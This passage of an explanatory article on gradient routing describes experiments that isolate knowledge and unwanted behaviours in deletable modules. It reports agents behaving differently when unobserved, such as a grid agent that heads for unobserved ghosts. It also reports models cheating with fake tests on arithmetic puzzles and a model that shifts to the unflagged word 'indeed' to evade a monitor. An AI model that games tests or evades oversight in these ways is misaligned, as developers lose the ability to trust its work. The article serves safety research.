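GRAM caught up with filtering as the models grew, but LoRA removed slightly more at every size. Roland and colleagues suggest that removal improves with scale because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they could learn equally well from other text. Larger models learn more that is specific to a subject, so they lose more when it is missing.

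All these results measure how well a model predicts text. They don't show whether a model without its virology module would fail at a dangerous laboratory task, or whether it would decline a question it could no longer answer instead of making something up. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it may never do so.

A model might also recover missing knowledge by reading about it. A reader of a forum post on GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether removal would still help once models can keep learning and work out what they lack. Someone replied that this would still take more compute, for example to read millions of tokens of virology. That requirement would hinder a casual user more than an attacker with money and a collection of papers.

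### Choosing between behaviours

Deleting knowledge is easier than removing a behaviour. A developer who deletes knowledge wants the model to fail at something, but a model that loses a behaviour still has to do something sensible in its place.

Cloud and colleagues tested this with the agent described earlier, which moves around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The developer wants the agent to reach the diamond, but can only sometimes tell which square it reached. Each square is randomly either under oversight or not, and the agent can see which. This setup is meant to imitate a model that knows when its work will be checked.

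In ordinary training, the agent received a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other target. Reaching an unobserved ghost therefore earned the same reward as reaching a diamond, and the agent learned to avoid observed ghosts but head for nearby unobserved ones. No reward could have fully specified the right behaviour, because the reward could not depend on which unobserved squares held ghosts.

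With gradient routing, labelled episodes updated only the expert module for the target the agent had reached. Unlabelled episodes updated the whole network as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues used only the diamond expert. The agent then headed for diamonds even where neither square was under oversight. It did reasonably well with as little as 1% oversight, and with 5% it performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much.

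With data filtering, one of those methods, the agent trained only on labelled episodes and failed to learn the task however long it trained. A version with access to every outcome did eventually learn from a similarly reduced number of episodes, so a shortage of episodes doesn't explain the failure. Data filtering may have failed because the labelled episodes were a skewed sample, since they all ended at squares under oversight. With gradient routing, the agent also learns from unlabelled episodes and needs labels only to sort the two behaviours.

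### What remains has to work

Removing the grid agent's ghost expert was safe because the diamond expert could already steer the agent by itself. Cloud and colleagues warn that the remaining modules won't always be able to work alone. Suppose one module of a coding model learns to read the task and another learns to write either an honest solution or a fake test. Deleting the second module would stop the model from writing fake tests, but it would also stop it from writing honest solutions.

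*Selective modularity* suggests occasionally training the network with the unwanted part removed, so that the rest learns to make reasonable predictions without it. But if the labels are imperfect, this can teach the remaining network the ability that the developer wants to delete.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* reduces that risk by training the remaining network on a separate task where cheating is impossible. In the experiment with arithmetic puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter model practised ordinary programming problems with its forget adapter switched off. After the researchers deleted the adapter, cheating fell to almost zero. The model's success rate on a version of the puzzles where it could not cheat was also about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning.

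Without routing, both adapters learned from every attempt. After one was deleted, the model solved about as many puzzles but still cheated on roughly 22% of attempts. Deleting an adapter was therefore not enough without routing, which put the cheating where the developer could remove it.

In one of the smaller experiments, a model answered simple questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor meant to flag these words missed "indeed", so penalising flagged answers taught the model to use it consistently. Gradient routing avoided this kind of switch to undetected cheating in all six small environments.

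### Compared with edits after training

Designating a location is most useful when a developer wants to remove something that the model will learn later in training. In the arithmetic experiment, researchers tried preventative steering. They extracted a cheating direction from the model's activations, added it during reinforcement learning and removed it afterwards. This reduced but didn't eliminate cheating, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with gradient routing.

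Inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt to account for the bad behaviour during training and then removes the prompt, had the same weaknesses in that test. But it matched gradient routing in a variant where only half the prompts allowed cheating, and it needs no new parameters. The advantage of gradient routing over simpler methods therefore depends on the task.

For knowledge, the main advantage of a known location over post-hoc unlearning is that fine-tuning restores less of what the developer removed. The disadvantage is that a module can cover too much. With GRAM's virology module, a developer could reduce all virology knowledge at once, but could not remove advice on making viruses more dangerous while keeping advice on vaccines, unless the two had separate labels and modules from the start.

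Steering is more flexible because a developer can find a new direction in an ordinary model whenever a problem appears, and can vary its strength from one request to the next. Steerling-8B allows this too, including for the unnamed concepts it discovers during training, but it guarantees a named location only for concepts on its original list. However, steering leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, and steering strongly enough to change the answer can make the text worse.

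Adapters added after pretraining are a useful compromise. The developer can see what the pretrained model is like before deciding what to isolate, and only has to label its behaviour during the next stage of training. But the developer still has to decide before the model learns the behaviour, so adapters wouldn't help if the problem were discovered only after release.

### From knowledge to dispositions

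Success with virology is weak evidence that developers could remove deception in the same way. Even among fields of knowledge, GRAM removed much less knowledge of cybersecurity, which overlaps with general text, than of Lisp. Deception overlaps even more with ordinary abilities. To deceive somebody, a model has to predict what that person believes and write something plausible, and it needs the same skills to teach a lesson or write a novel.

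A developer would therefore have to remove the tendency to deceive and leave those skills intact. The experiments on cheating are the closest evidence that this is possible. In some cases, the forget adapter generalised to other forms of cheating in other environments, which suggests that it had learned something broader than one trick. The effect also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on coding transcripts that included cheating. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model never cheated, even when prompted to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts.

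However, each of these experiments isolated a tendency while the model was learning it from a particular set of examples or rewards. A model may learn to deceive from many sources in pretraining, most of them unlabelled. In the arithmetic experiment, the model already cheated on 4.7% of attempts before the researchers added the adapters. Deleting an adapter can't erase what the frozen base model had already learned about cheating, so later training that rewards cheating could bring the tendency back.
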